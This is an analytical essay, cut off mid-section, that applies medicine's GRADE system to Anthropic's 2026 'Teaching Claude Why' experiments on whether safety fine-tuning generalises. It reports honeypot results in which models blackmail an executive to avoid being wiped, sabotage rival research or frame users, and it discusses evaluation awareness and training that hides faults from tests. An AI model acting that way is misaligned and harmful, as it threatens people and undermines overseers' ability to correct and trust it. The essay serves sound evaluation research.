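# Grading the evidence that safety fine-tuning generalises: GRADE applied to a single developer's evaluations

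## What GRADE rates and what safety fine-tuning is

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system from medicine for rating how certain a body of research evidence is. Researchers use it in systematic reviews, which collect and combine all the research on one question, to tell readers how far to trust a result. Panels that write clinical guidelines use it when deciding what to recommend. The rating is high, moderate, low or very low.

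Safety fine-tuning is further training of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to make it behave more safely. Companies that do this often report that the improvement generalises, meaning it holds in situations unlike those used in the training. This is a claim about the effect of an intervention, which is the kind of claim GRADE rates.

### Where GRADE came from

By the late 1990s medicine had too many grading schemes. One of the first came from the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination, which in 1979 ranked evidence by study design alone, rating randomised trials as good, cohort and case-control studies as fair, and expert opinion as poor. *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* (Atkins, Eccles and colleagues, 2004) calls this scheme too simple. A small, badly designed trial counted as top-level evidence, and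 so did two trials that contradicted each other.

Its successors were more elaborate without being clearly better. Atkins and colleagues had twelve assessors score six prominent systems against twelve criteria. The assessors agreed poorly with one another. They found only one system suitable for all questions of effectiveness, harm, diagnosis and prognosis, and concluded that all the existing approaches had important shortcomings. Most of them had helped to develop one of the six, and they admit that familiarity may have biased them. They belonged to the GRADE Working Group, which was building a replacement and, according to its *What is GRADE?*, began in 2000 as an informal collaboration.

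*GRADE* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) describes two cases in which weak evidence led to harmful medical decisions. For a decade, organisations recommended hormone replacement therapy to postmenopausal women because they believed it protected the heart. They relied on observational studies with inconsistent results, which the GRADE system would have rated as very low-quality evidence. Randomised trials later found no protection and possibly some harm. In the second case, the US Food and Drug Administration licensed encainide and flecainide because the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats associated with sudden death. A randomised trial then showed that they increased sudden death. The agency had relied on a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters.

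Organisations adopted GRADE quickly, with more than 25 using it by 2008, including the World Health Organization and Cochrane, the international network that produces systematic reviews. Since 2006 the *BMJ* has asked guideline writers to preferably use GRADE. The Working Group now counts more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries that endorse or use it.

Over twenty years, GRADE guidance spread across many articles, some of them out of date. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt (2025) proposes to fix this with Core GRADE, a simplified statement of the system in seven *BMJ* papers. In *Core GRADE 1*, Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) limit it to the judgments needed to compare care options for individual patients. Experienced GRADE methodologists developed Core GRADE, but the GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed it. The Working Group also discourages "modified GRADE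 approaches", so anyone who changes the rules to apply them in another field should clearly label the result as modified.

### What a rating means

*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range. The threshold can be zero, if the question is whether the treatment has any effect, or the smallest difference that patients would consider important. Reviewers write that a treatment improves an outcome when certainty is high, that it likely does when certainty is moderate, and that it may when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they write that they are very uncertain.

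A GRADE rating applies to all the evidence on one outcome, not to a single paper or a treatment as a whole. The same trials can support high certainty about deaths but lower certainty about quality of life, for instance if researchers could trace who had died but many patients stopped returning questionnaires.

A low rating means the evidence is uncertain, though people often misread it as a verdict against the treatment. Guyatt and colleagues discuss a review that compared reduced with standard doses of corticosteroids in patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. There were 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with the reduced dose, but the 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies, ran from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more. The width of that interval is enough to bring the certainty down to low. The best estimate still favours the reduced dose,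 so the right summary is that it may reduce deaths. Claiming that the dose makes no difference would also require evidence, and GRADE has separate wording for that claim ("little to no" benefit), which varies across the same four levels of certainty.

### From starting level to final rating

The starting level depends on the design of the studies. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high because chance decides who gets the treatment, so apart from the treatment the groups differ only by luck. In non-randomised studies, patients or their doctors choose. Those who took the drug may have been younger, richer or less ill, and we can never be confident that statistical adjustment has removed such differences. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that non-randomised evidence starts at low for this reason. Studies with no comparison group nearly always drop from there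 to very low.

Reviewers then look for five kinds of weakness, which GRADE calls domains.

*Risk of bias* covers flaws in the design or conduct of the studies that could systematically push results away from the truth. In one common flaw, the people who judge the outcome know which patients received the drug.

*Imprecision* means there is too little data to draw a firm conclusion. The usual sign is a confidence interval that crosses the chosen threshold, as in the vasculitis review.

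*Inconsistency* means the studies found effects of different sizes. *Core GRADE 3* (2025) has reviewers check whether an explanation they proposed in advance can account for the differences before counting them against the evidence.

*Indirectness* is a mismatch between the question the studies answered and the question a decision-maker has. GRADE users break a question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) calls the decision-maker's version the target PICO. Any of the four parts can be mismatched, as with the irregular heartbeats, where the mismatch was in the outcome.

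*Publication bias* arises when studies stay unpublished because of their results. The missing results are typically disappointing, so the published evidence looks more favourable than the full evidence would.

A serious concern lowers the certainty rating by one level and a very serious concern lowers it by two, according to Cochrane's training slides *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021). These deductions add up, and several minor concerns can together lower the rating by a level, but it cannot fall below "very low".

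Reviewers can also raise a rating, though Core GRADE allows this only for non-randomised studies without serious flaws. One reason is a large effect. Observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were about four and a half times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. Guyatt and colleagues think this justifies raising the rating one level, because hidden differences between families are unlikely to explain so big a gap. The other reason is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment produces more of the effect. The 2008 account of GRADE also let reviewers rate up when every plausible bias would have made the effect look smaller than it is. The Working Group still lists this third reason, but Core GRADE leaves it out.

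An example from Guyatt and colleagues, in their paper on indirectness, shows the whole calculation. Patients with a narrowed mitral valve in the heart can have it opened through a catheter or by surgery. They want to know which procedure better protects them from the symptoms of heart failure over the long term. A systematic review found randomised trials of the two, so the evidence started at high. None of the trials had followed symptoms for long enough. The investigators had measured the area of the valve at 30 months, on the reasoning that patients with larger valve areas generally have fewer symptoms. The reviewers rated down for that indirect outcome, and also for imprecision and for inconsistency. If high counts as 4 and very low as 1, the sum is:

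4 (randomised trials) − 1 (imprecision) − 1 (inconsistency) − 1 (indirectness) = 1 (very low)

Random assignment to the procedures was still not enough to answer the patients' question. The result also does not show that the procedures are equally good. The numbers only keep track of the deductions, each of which is a judgment that another reviewer could dispute. Guyatt and colleagues conceded in 2008 that certainty is a continuum and that any division into categories is somewhat arbitrary. They thought the benefits of a simple and visible scale outweighed this drawback.

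### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. It contains a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights, usually in stages.

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer (the company that trains the model) runs a very large amount of text through the network. At each point the network predicts the next word or part of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any kind of text, a legal contract or a blackmail letter equally well, but it does not reliably act as an assistant.

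Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of material. This often consists of example conversations in which an assistant answers well, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers or attempts a task, and a scoring procedure rates each attempt. The scores may come from people, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. The algorithm then makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, as a programmer would, so developers have to test the model to find out what the training has done.

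Safety fine-tuning uses the same tools. A developer might collect conversations in which the assistant declines to help build a weapon, or use reinforcement learning that penalises the model for deceiving the user. Another technique, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a base model on machine-written documents instead of example conversations. The documents can be stories, such as ones about an AI system that behaves well under pressure.

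The test is called an evaluation. The developer writes a set of prompts or whole scenarios and runs the model on each, often many times, because the same prompt can produce different responses. A grader, which can be a person but is more often another language model, then decides whether each response counts as misbehaviour. The result is a rate, say 12 bad responses in 100, and the effect of the safety training is the difference between the rates with and without it. These two rates correspond to the results for the treatment and control groups in a trial.

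Some evaluations ask the model direct questions. Others are honeypots, staged scenarios that give the model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. For example, the model might be running a company's email and find a plan to replace it and an embarrassing secret about the manager in charge. A honeypot can fail if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

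### What it means for the training to generalise

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so the value of safety fine-tuning depends on how the model behaves in situations the training did not cover.

Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations in which it refuses to help users forge invoices. The easiest test of generalisation is the same request in new words. A request to forge a medical certificate is further from the training. The test is further still if the model is working on its own in a company's accounting software, with no user to refuse, and forging an invoice would let it finish its task. Researchers call situations that differ in kind from the training data out-of-distribution, but there is no sharp line where they begin, and "the training generalises" means little unless we know how far and to what.

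The score on a nearby test cannot distinguish a model that has learned a broad tendency to avoid fraud from one that has learned only to refuse messages containing the word "invoice". Both would score perfectly on reworded invoice requests, but they would behave differently in the accounting software, with different consequences for the company that relied on them.

A claim that safety fine-tuning generalises can be put in GRADE's terms: the training is the intervention, the same model without it is the comparison, and the outcome is how often the model misbehaves in situations of some stated kind. GRADE does allow for interested parties. Guyatt and colleagues advise suspicion when the evidence consists of small industry-funded studies, and their paper on indirectness describes drug companies that tested new products against weak alternatives. But in medicine, one party seldom controls so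 much of the evidence. A drug company does not own the patients or decide what counts as a death, whereas an AI developer can invent the training method, own the model, write the scenarios, choose the grader and publish the report. Do GRADE's starting levels and its five deductions still work when one company supplies all of that?

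## One developer's evidence: the 2026 report Teaching Claude Why

All the evidence here comes from experiments that Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published in May 2026. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the training generalised. For example, teaching a model to advise users about ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated blackmail in staged scenarios where the model worked alone.

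The report appeared on a blog that Anthropic uses for research notes and early findings it does not think warrant full publication. Anthropic also published a shorter version for general readers, *Teaching Claude why*.

### The agentic misalignment scenarios

The blackmail test comes from a study Anthropic released in June 2025. Its researchers placed 16 leading models, from Anthropic and its competitors, in simulated companies. According to VentureBeat, the models had access to company email and could act autonomously. In one version of the best-known scenario, the model learns from emails that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model with the approval of the company's leaders. The wipe would also prevent the model from pursuing its goal of serving American interests. The model can either threaten to expose the affair or let the wipe go ahead.

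The researchers called the harmful choice agentic misalignment, meaning that a model working as an agent takes harmful action on its own initiative to advance its goals. Their other scenarios covered corporate espionage and murder, according to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that looks for different failures in newer models.

Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, in a scenario the researchers had deliberately designed to limit its choices. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic stressed this limitation, and that the researchers expected leading models to refuse harmful requests in normal circumstances. They still thought the similar results across developers pointed to a fundamental risk. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of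 the study was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, describes two more settings that Anthropic added later. In the research sabotage setting, the model can sabotage the research of a competing AI. In the framing setting, it can frame a user for serious crimes to gain something such as wealth or power. Anthropic's staff built all these honeypots by hand.

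Scores on these honeypots cannot show how often such situations arise in ordinary use. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, it had never seen Claude do anything comparably bad in the real world.

### Why the models misbehaved

Kutasov and colleagues first asked where the behaviour came from. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident, or it might have been a side effect of training for other skills. They came to favour a third explanation, that the safety training had a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of chat conversations in which the model had no tools. They argue that a model given an email account and a crisis treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as it predicts an AI in that story would. Those predictions come from pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines.

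*Teaching Claude Why* describes a test that changed the AI's name in a sabotage scenario about cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although it misbehaved often even as Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that the model could stop acting as that character.

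Because stories may have been part of the problem, *Teaching Claude Why* tested whether better stories would help. The researchers had a base model write fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories (a token is a word or part of a word), then on ordinary chat transcripts so that it could hold a conversation. The comparison model had only the chat training. The model trained on stories misbehaved significantly less in the honeypots, even though the researchers had not asked for stories about blackmail or anything else in the tests.

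Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models. Anthropic had pretrained both models before it published the 2025 study, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the scenarios.

### Training close to the test

The obvious remedy was to train the model on scenarios like the ones it had failed. The researchers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of new honeypots with the same structure, in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They collected responses, used a language model to discard any in which the assistant took the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens.

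Training only on examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations had surprisingly little effect. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over blackmail, research sabotage and framing, fell from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model, which scores answers during Anthropic's reinforcement learning, worked even less well. The researchers attribute this to the preference model itself being poor at identifying good behaviour in these settings.

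The researchers then changed what the refusals contained by adding an instruction to the prompt when generating the responses and deleting it before training. The most effective instruction told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans.

In two sample responses, the AI behaves well, but it gives much attention to ethics only in the one written with the instruction. Without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats declines to sabotage a rival system after reasoning mostly about which system keeps vessels safer. With it, an AI that could falsify performance data to influence an unfair decision works through its obligations and decides to object through proper channels.

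Training on the reasoned responses lowered the rate to about 3%. Enlarging that dataset from about 29 million to about 85 million tokens lowered the rate further, to about 1%. The researchers repeated some of the measurements with every dataset cut to 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the improvement.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples work better when the assistant shows admirable reasoning for its choice. The experiment supports this, though the instruction also pushed the responses towards openness and deference to humans.

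### Advice about someone else's dilemma

A test so close to the training cannot show how far an improvement generalises, so the researchers wanted training data that looked quite different from the test. In the "difficult advice" set, the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. The assistant has no action to take and only gives a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution.

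In one example, a security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any automated defence affecting more than 10% of network capacity. The rule was introduced after an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the approval delay. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to pick a number, asks what caused the earlier failure and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automated system more authority.

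Training Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of this material lowered it to the same rate as training it on the 85 million tokens of honeypots. Teaching Claude Why gives that rate as zero in its opening summary, but its later comparisons imply about 1%.

Claude did most of the work of producing the dataset. It started from the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, a willingness to take extreme action for the model's own interests. Claude drew up relevant principles from these and wrote scenarios to test them. It drafted and revised each user's question, then answered it while prompted to follow the constitution. Finally, a new instance of Claude rewrote the answer to fit the constitution as closely as possible. The data's format was therefore very different from that of the honeypots, but the researchers had aimed its content at the same fault.

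The researchers also left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. When they didn't revise the questions, the rate was 2%, a difference within the error bars. When they skipped the final rewriting of the answers, it was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training. Most of the benefit therefore depended on Claude's ability to improve its own answers when given the constitution.

### The automated alignment assessment

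The honeypots could not show whether the training had improved behaviour more broadly. To test this, the researchers used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, in which one language model investigates another.

In the version that Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers wrote about 400 short instructions for the auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4.1. Each described a situation to create. One was to use philosophical argument to lead the model being tested towards copying its own weights to an unauthorised server. Another was to pose as a user of a coding tool who gradually reveals a drug-making operation. The auditor played the users and invented the results of any tools, and it could go back and try a different approach. A typical investigation included at least 60 queries to the model being tested.

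Claude Opus 4.1 also graded the transcripts, scoring each from 0 to 100% on measures such as deception of the user, self-preservation and cooperation with misuse. The broadest measure, "misaligned behavior", covers many kinds of harmful conduct. The result is an average score over all the situations, not the percentage of runs in which the model did something wrong. Anthropic's researchers checked many scores by hand, but acknowledge that many criteria are subjective and that the grader's judgment adds uncertainty.

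Anthropic has revised the assessment between models. For Claude Opus 4.5, it ran about 600 instructions three times each, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor and grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 includes a separate comparison with other companies' models, made with Petri, an open-source relative of the internal tool. OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude model graded the transcripts in that comparison.

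The two kinds of training no longer looked equivalent on the assessment in the May 2026 experiments. Kutasov and colleagues compared Sonnet 4 with models trained on the smaller honeypot set, the larger one, or difficult advice. Training on difficult advice gave the best result for overall misaligned behaviour. They write that training on material close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour on these held-out measures, which the models had not been trained on. They regard such training as risky because it hides a problem from the test without doing much to remove it.

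This is the report's most useful comparison for judging generalisation, because two models with nearly the same honeypot score behaved differently elsewhere.

### Teaching the constitution

The researchers next tried to teach the constitution directly through synthetic document fine-tuning. They had Claude list about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split these into several thousand subtypes. Claude then wrote documents of each kind, revised them and scored them for consistency with the constitution. Some documents criticised the constitution or were neutral about it, because the researchers wanted the collection to resemble real writing on the internet.

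*Teaching Claude Why* describes training base models on these documents and then on generic chat data, and comparing them with a model trained only on the same chat data. A collection of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. In the best result, a large collection with more emphasis on positive stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail and start from models with little safety training, so they are not directly comparable with the fall from 22% to 3%.

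The rate kept falling as the collection grew, up to 350 million tokens. The smaller collections also had slightly different contents, which confounds the comparison, though the researchers expect the effect to be negligible. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) about characters with good "mental health" lowered the rates of blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The characters set boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. The researchers are unsure whether these skills mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

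A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Models that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions about values and on the blackmail test, which suggests that they had absorbed some of it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Reinforcement learning and unused tools

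Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after this kind of training, and it could undo the gains. To check, the researchers prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model. They trained one only on generic data, mostly harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. They trained the other three on constitutional documents, followed in one case by the same generic data, in another by high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, and in the third by answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to reduce harmful behaviour.

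The versions that behaved better at the start of safety-focused reinforcement learning kept their lead throughout, on the honeypots, the constitution tests and the automated assessment. The researchers chose the training tasks most likely to reduce misbehaviour, and they do not claim that their methods would protect a model from training that rewards cheating.

In the last experiment, the researchers started from the base model beneath Claude Sonnet 4, gave it some initial fine-tuning and then varied the reinforcement learning tasks. The ordinary tasks were chats in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to trick the model into complying. The altered versions kept the user's message but had more varied background instructions and added descriptions of tools. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present.

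Honeypot scores improved faster when the altered tasks were mixed in than with the ordinary chats alone. Kutasov and colleagues call this improvement "small but significant" where they present the experiment, but they write in their introduction that the change substantially reduced agentic misalignment. Either way, including tools that the model never needed during training somewhat changed its behaviour in scenarios where it did use tools.

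### The models Anthropic released

In the version of the report for general readers, Anthropic states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment evaluation, with no blackmail. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached their low misalignment scores after training on synthetic honeypots resembling the test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, they are the only released models trained this way. Anthropic also states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it never trained that model on such prompts.

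A model trained on situations similar to a test can do well on that test and still misbehave elsewhere, as Sonnet 4.5 did. It took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts from the suite, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the later Claude 4.6 models.

Anthropic published less evidence for Haiku 4.5. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* omits the full results of the suite because the model often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the scores to represent its behaviour in real situations. The card does report an almost perfect rate of good behaviour, with a handful of bad edge cases in which the model may have misunderstood the scenario. These cases may not have involved blackmail, so they do not necessarily contradict the later statement, but a reader cannot check the zero for Haiku 4.5 against a published count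 in the card.

The zero for Opus 4.5 is better evidence of generalisation, since that model had not trained on similar scenarios. It had trained on data much like the difficult advice set. But it also differed from earlier models in many other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues mention more ordinary improvements to data, tasks and rewards over the same period. The experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku-class models are therefore a better guide to what each method does by itself.

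Anthropic calls the honeypots "held out" because it did not train these later models on them, but they still influenced the work. The researchers report that they tried many variants of their datasets to find solutions that did well on a held-out test, and that agentic misalignment was one of the tests they tracked for this purpose.

### Limitations and ownership

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their honeypots cover a few specific scenarios and their automated assessment covers a finite list of failures, so they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that neither would detect. They say that Opus 4.5's result of zero on their current tests does not guarantee safety. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized models, and they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also cannot fully explain why models learn the constitution better from documents than from chats.

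Under the heading "lab-specific factors", *Teaching Claude Why* notes that Anthropic developed the methods with its own training infrastructure, evaluations and constitution. Another company might find that undocumented details matter or that its base models respond differently. The report calls for replication across laboratories, better evaluations and adversarial testing before anyone can be justifiably confident in the results. A related study on the same blog that month, *Model Spec Midtraining*, also came from Anthropic.

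Other organisations did have some part in testing the released models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined an early version of Opus 4.5, for example. In the May 2026 experiments, however, every element came from one company:

| Element | Owner | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Anthropic | Its alignment researchers devised them |
| Base models | Anthropic | Mainly those beneath Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 |
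| Training data | Anthropic | Its own models wrote the honeypots, advice, documents and stories |
| Test scenarios | Anthropic | Staff built the honeypots by hand and wrote the audit instructions |
| Grader | Anthropic | Claude models graded the automated assessment |
| Constitution | Anthropic | The same document guided the training data and the tests of the model's values |
| Choice of what to publish | Anthropic | The report appeared on the company's own blog |

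## Stating the claim and choosing the starting level

The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had eliminated blackmail from its production models. A GRADE user cannot rate that claim, or the claim that "the method generalises", until they specify the situations, the training, the comparison and the measurement.

### Filling in the four parts

In medicine, the population is a group of patients. For safety fine-tuning, it consists of the models that are trained and the situations they encounter afterwards. A company deciding whether to adopt the methods of Kutasov and colleagues cares about its next model, which may be larger than the ones they trained and will encounter situations nobody has listed.

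The description of the intervention needs to say how the training data was made and how much of it was used. "Training on ethical advice" is too vague, since the benefit depended heavily on the final rewriting of the answers. Guyatt and colleagues warn in their paper on indirectness that a poor description of an intervention can prevent anyone from repeating it. The method also changes over time, because Anthropic's researchers used the best Claude model available for each step, and anyone who repeats the process with a newer model will produce different data. The amount is easier to state, at 3 million tokens of difficult advice or up to 350 million tokens of documents about the constitution.

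The choice of comparison can decide the result. On the honeypot score, the model trained on difficult advice looks much better than Claude Sonnet 4 without extra training, but no better than the model trained on the largest set of synthetic honeypots.

Another option is to give the comparison model an equal amount of extra training on other material. This acts as a placebo, because any further training might change a model's behaviour, whatever its content. The comparison model in the experiment with stories had no such training, so it was trained on 14 million fewer tokens. The difficult advice experiment came closer to a placebo, because the model trained on answers without the final rewriting behaved little better than Sonnet 4 with no extra training. Extra training in that format therefore explains little of the improvement, most of which comes from the content of the rewritten answers.

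The outcome can be a rate in a test, which developers can measure in an afternoon, or the model's behaviour in use, which is what matters to the people the model might harm.

Researchers who experiment on animals to learn about patients face a similar gap. Hooijmans, de Vries and colleagues (2018) worked out how to apply GRADE to animal studies in *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence*. They ask reviewers to write a clinical question first, then derive an animal question from it. In their example, the clinical question is whether probiotics prevent infections, organ failure and death in people with severe acute pancreatitis. The animal question is whether they reduce deaths, tissue damage and the spread of bacteria in laboratory animals with induced pancreatitis.

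In *GRADE Guidelines 30*, Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues similarly advise researchers to describe the ideal mathematical model for a question before they build or choose one, so that the available data do not determine its structure. The same order suits AI evaluations. If a developer writes the question after seeing which tests it can run, the tests will match the question perfectly, but a customer may learn very little from them.

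### Three versions of the claim

Here are three ways to state the claim for *Teaching Claude Why*:

| | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in the blackmail, sabotage and framing honeypots | Claude models of similar size in simulated work unlike both the training and the honeypots | New models from any developer, in ordinary use |
| Intervention | The difficult advice set of 3 million tokens | Advice data and constitutional documents made by the same process | Training that teaches a model the reasons for good behaviour |
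| Comparison | Claude Sonnet 4 with no extra training | The same model after an equal amount of other safety training | The best existing safety training |
| Outcome | Percentage of runs with misbehaviour | Percentage of runs with a seriously harmful act | Seriously harmful acts per million uses |

The experiments on Sonnet 4 test the narrow claim almost directly. The middle claim needs tests that the developer did not use while choosing its training data. Lynch and colleagues describe some possible tests in their follow-up study, where models working as agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers.

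Regulators and customers would most like to see the broad claim rated. It is also close to the lesson Kutasov and colleagues draw, that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing examples alone. They hope other developers will be able to apply similar techniques.

Each version needs its own rating, even though one report supplies most of the evidence for all three. GRADE permits this. In Clarity Research's *Core GRADE Frequently Asked Questions*, a reviewer who has only one small trial asks whether to apply GRADE, and Guyatt replies that people considering a treatment should know how certain its effects are, however many studies exist.

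### Any effect, or an effect that matters

The rater next chooses how large an effect the rating is about. In their paper on the target of the rating, Guyatt and colleagues call the zero threshold the null, and they call the smallest difference that matters to patients the minimal important difference (MID).

Reviewers pick a threshold, such as the minimal important difference (MID), and then estimate the effect. If the estimate lies beyond the MID, they rate their certainty that the effect is important. Otherwise, they rate their certainty that the treatment makes little or no difference.

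The claim that reviewers choose to rate can change the rating even when the data stay the same. A review of corticosteroids for pneumonia found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 6 to 52 fewer. Reviewers have no reason to rate down for imprecision if they ask whether the drugs prevent any deaths, or if they set the minimal important difference (MID) at 5 deaths per 1,000. If they set it at 10, part of the interval lies below the threshold and they rate the evidence down one level.

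An MID has to be an absolute number, because patients may care a great deal about a fall in risk from 40% to 20% but hardly at all about a fall from 2% to 1%, though both halve the risk. Guyatt and colleagues add that the threshold should reflect the values of patients or of another target population, such as the general public.

AI safety has no agreed minimal important difference (MID), and medicine's methods for finding one do not help much. Established MIDs mostly concern outcomes that patients report themselves, such as pain or quality of life, where patients can feel whether a change is large enough to matter. No user would notice a model's rate of serious misbehaviour falling from 10 per million uses to 5, although that would prevent 5,000 harmful acts over a billion uses.

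Harmful acts also differ in severity, but a simple rate gives a misleading email the same weight as a sabotaged power grid. It is unclear whose values should apply, because the victims may never have used the model. A developer that chose the threshold by itself would be setting the standard for its own product.

This makes the null attractive. Guyatt and colleagues accept it for systematic reviews, partly because there is usually little evidence on people's values. Reviewers can also leave judgments of importance to guideline panels, which typically consult more people. A reviewer of AI evidence could similarly leave them to a regulator.

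But the null is such a low threshold that even the fall from 22% to 15% after training on plain honeypot refusals would count as an effect. Reviewers who use the null also sometimes still have to decide how large an effect must be to matter. When an estimate is close to zero, they rate their certainty that there is "little to no" effect, and they need an MID to define "little". Anyone claiming that difficult advice and the large honeypot set work equally well on the test needs an MID for the same reason.

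One reasonable proposal, which is not part of GRADE, is to use the null as the threshold for the narrow and middle claims and to word them accordingly, for example "the training likely reduces misbehaviour in these tests". The broad claim should have a minimal important difference (MID), expressed in harmful acts per million uses and set by someone other than the developer before the results are known.

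### A hypothetical rate in use

To compare an effect with an MID, reviewers must convert the relative effect into an absolute one. They multiply the relative risk (the rate with the treatment divided by the rate without it) by the baseline risk (the expected rate without the treatment).

Suppose a model commits 10 seriously harmful acts per million uses. This number is invented. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the original 2025 study, the researchers wrote that they knew of no real deployment in which a model had misbehaved in this way, so they had no measured rate to offer. Suppose also that safety training has the same relative effect in use as in the honeypots, where the best set of reasoned refusals lowered misbehaviour from 22% to about 3%. The relative risk is 3 ÷ 22, or about 0.14, which gives:

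10 per million × 0.14 = 1.4 per million

The training would prevent 8.6 harmful acts per million uses. In the honeypots, the same relative risk meant 190 fewer bad runs per 1,000. Other invented baselines give very different results:

| Assumed harmful acts per million uses | Remaining after training | Prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 140 | 860 |

With an MID of 5 per million, the training would make an important difference at a baseline of 10 or 1,000 but not at 0.1, even though the honeypot score is the same in all three cases.

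The choice of baseline matters in animal research too. Hooijmans and colleagues applied their method to three studies of probiotics in 102 rats, where treatment multiplied the odds of death by 0.54. Since 47% of the untreated rats died, the treatment would prevent about 15 deaths per 100 rats. Among patients, whose risk of death they put at 10 to 30%, the same odds ratio would prevent between 4 and 11 deaths per 100. The confidence interval was wide enough to include no benefit. The researchers suggest using the patients' baseline to inform treatment, and the animals' baseline if the aim is only to see whether a drug looks promising.

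Brozek and colleagues point out that multiplying a relative effect by a baseline risk is a very simple model. Under their rule for such cases, reviewers rate the evidence for each input, and the output can be no more certain than the least certain input that makes a real difference to it. The table shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. Nobody has measured that baseline, so a claim about the number of harmful acts prevented in use can only be rated very low certainty, however good the experiments are.

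A claim that the training reduces harmful acts by some unknown amount avoids this problem because it needs no baseline. It still depends on the relative effect carrying over from testing to real use. Doctors often have good reason to assume this. In the answers published by Clarity Research, Guyatt writes that relative effects differ between groups of patients far less often than baseline risks do. There is no comparable evidence for safety training, and the main case already contains a counterexample. Training on difficult advice and training on the large honeypot set had the same effect on the honeypot score but different effects on Anthropic's broader automated assessment. The relative effect of at least one must therefore have changed with the situation.

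### Copies of one model compared with groups of patients

Randomised trials start with a high rating because they guard against what Guyatt and colleagues, in their paper on risk of bias, call prognostic imbalance, where one group would have done better even without the treatment. In a large trial, random assignment usually spreads the characteristics that affect outcomes about evenly between the groups, including those nobody measured.

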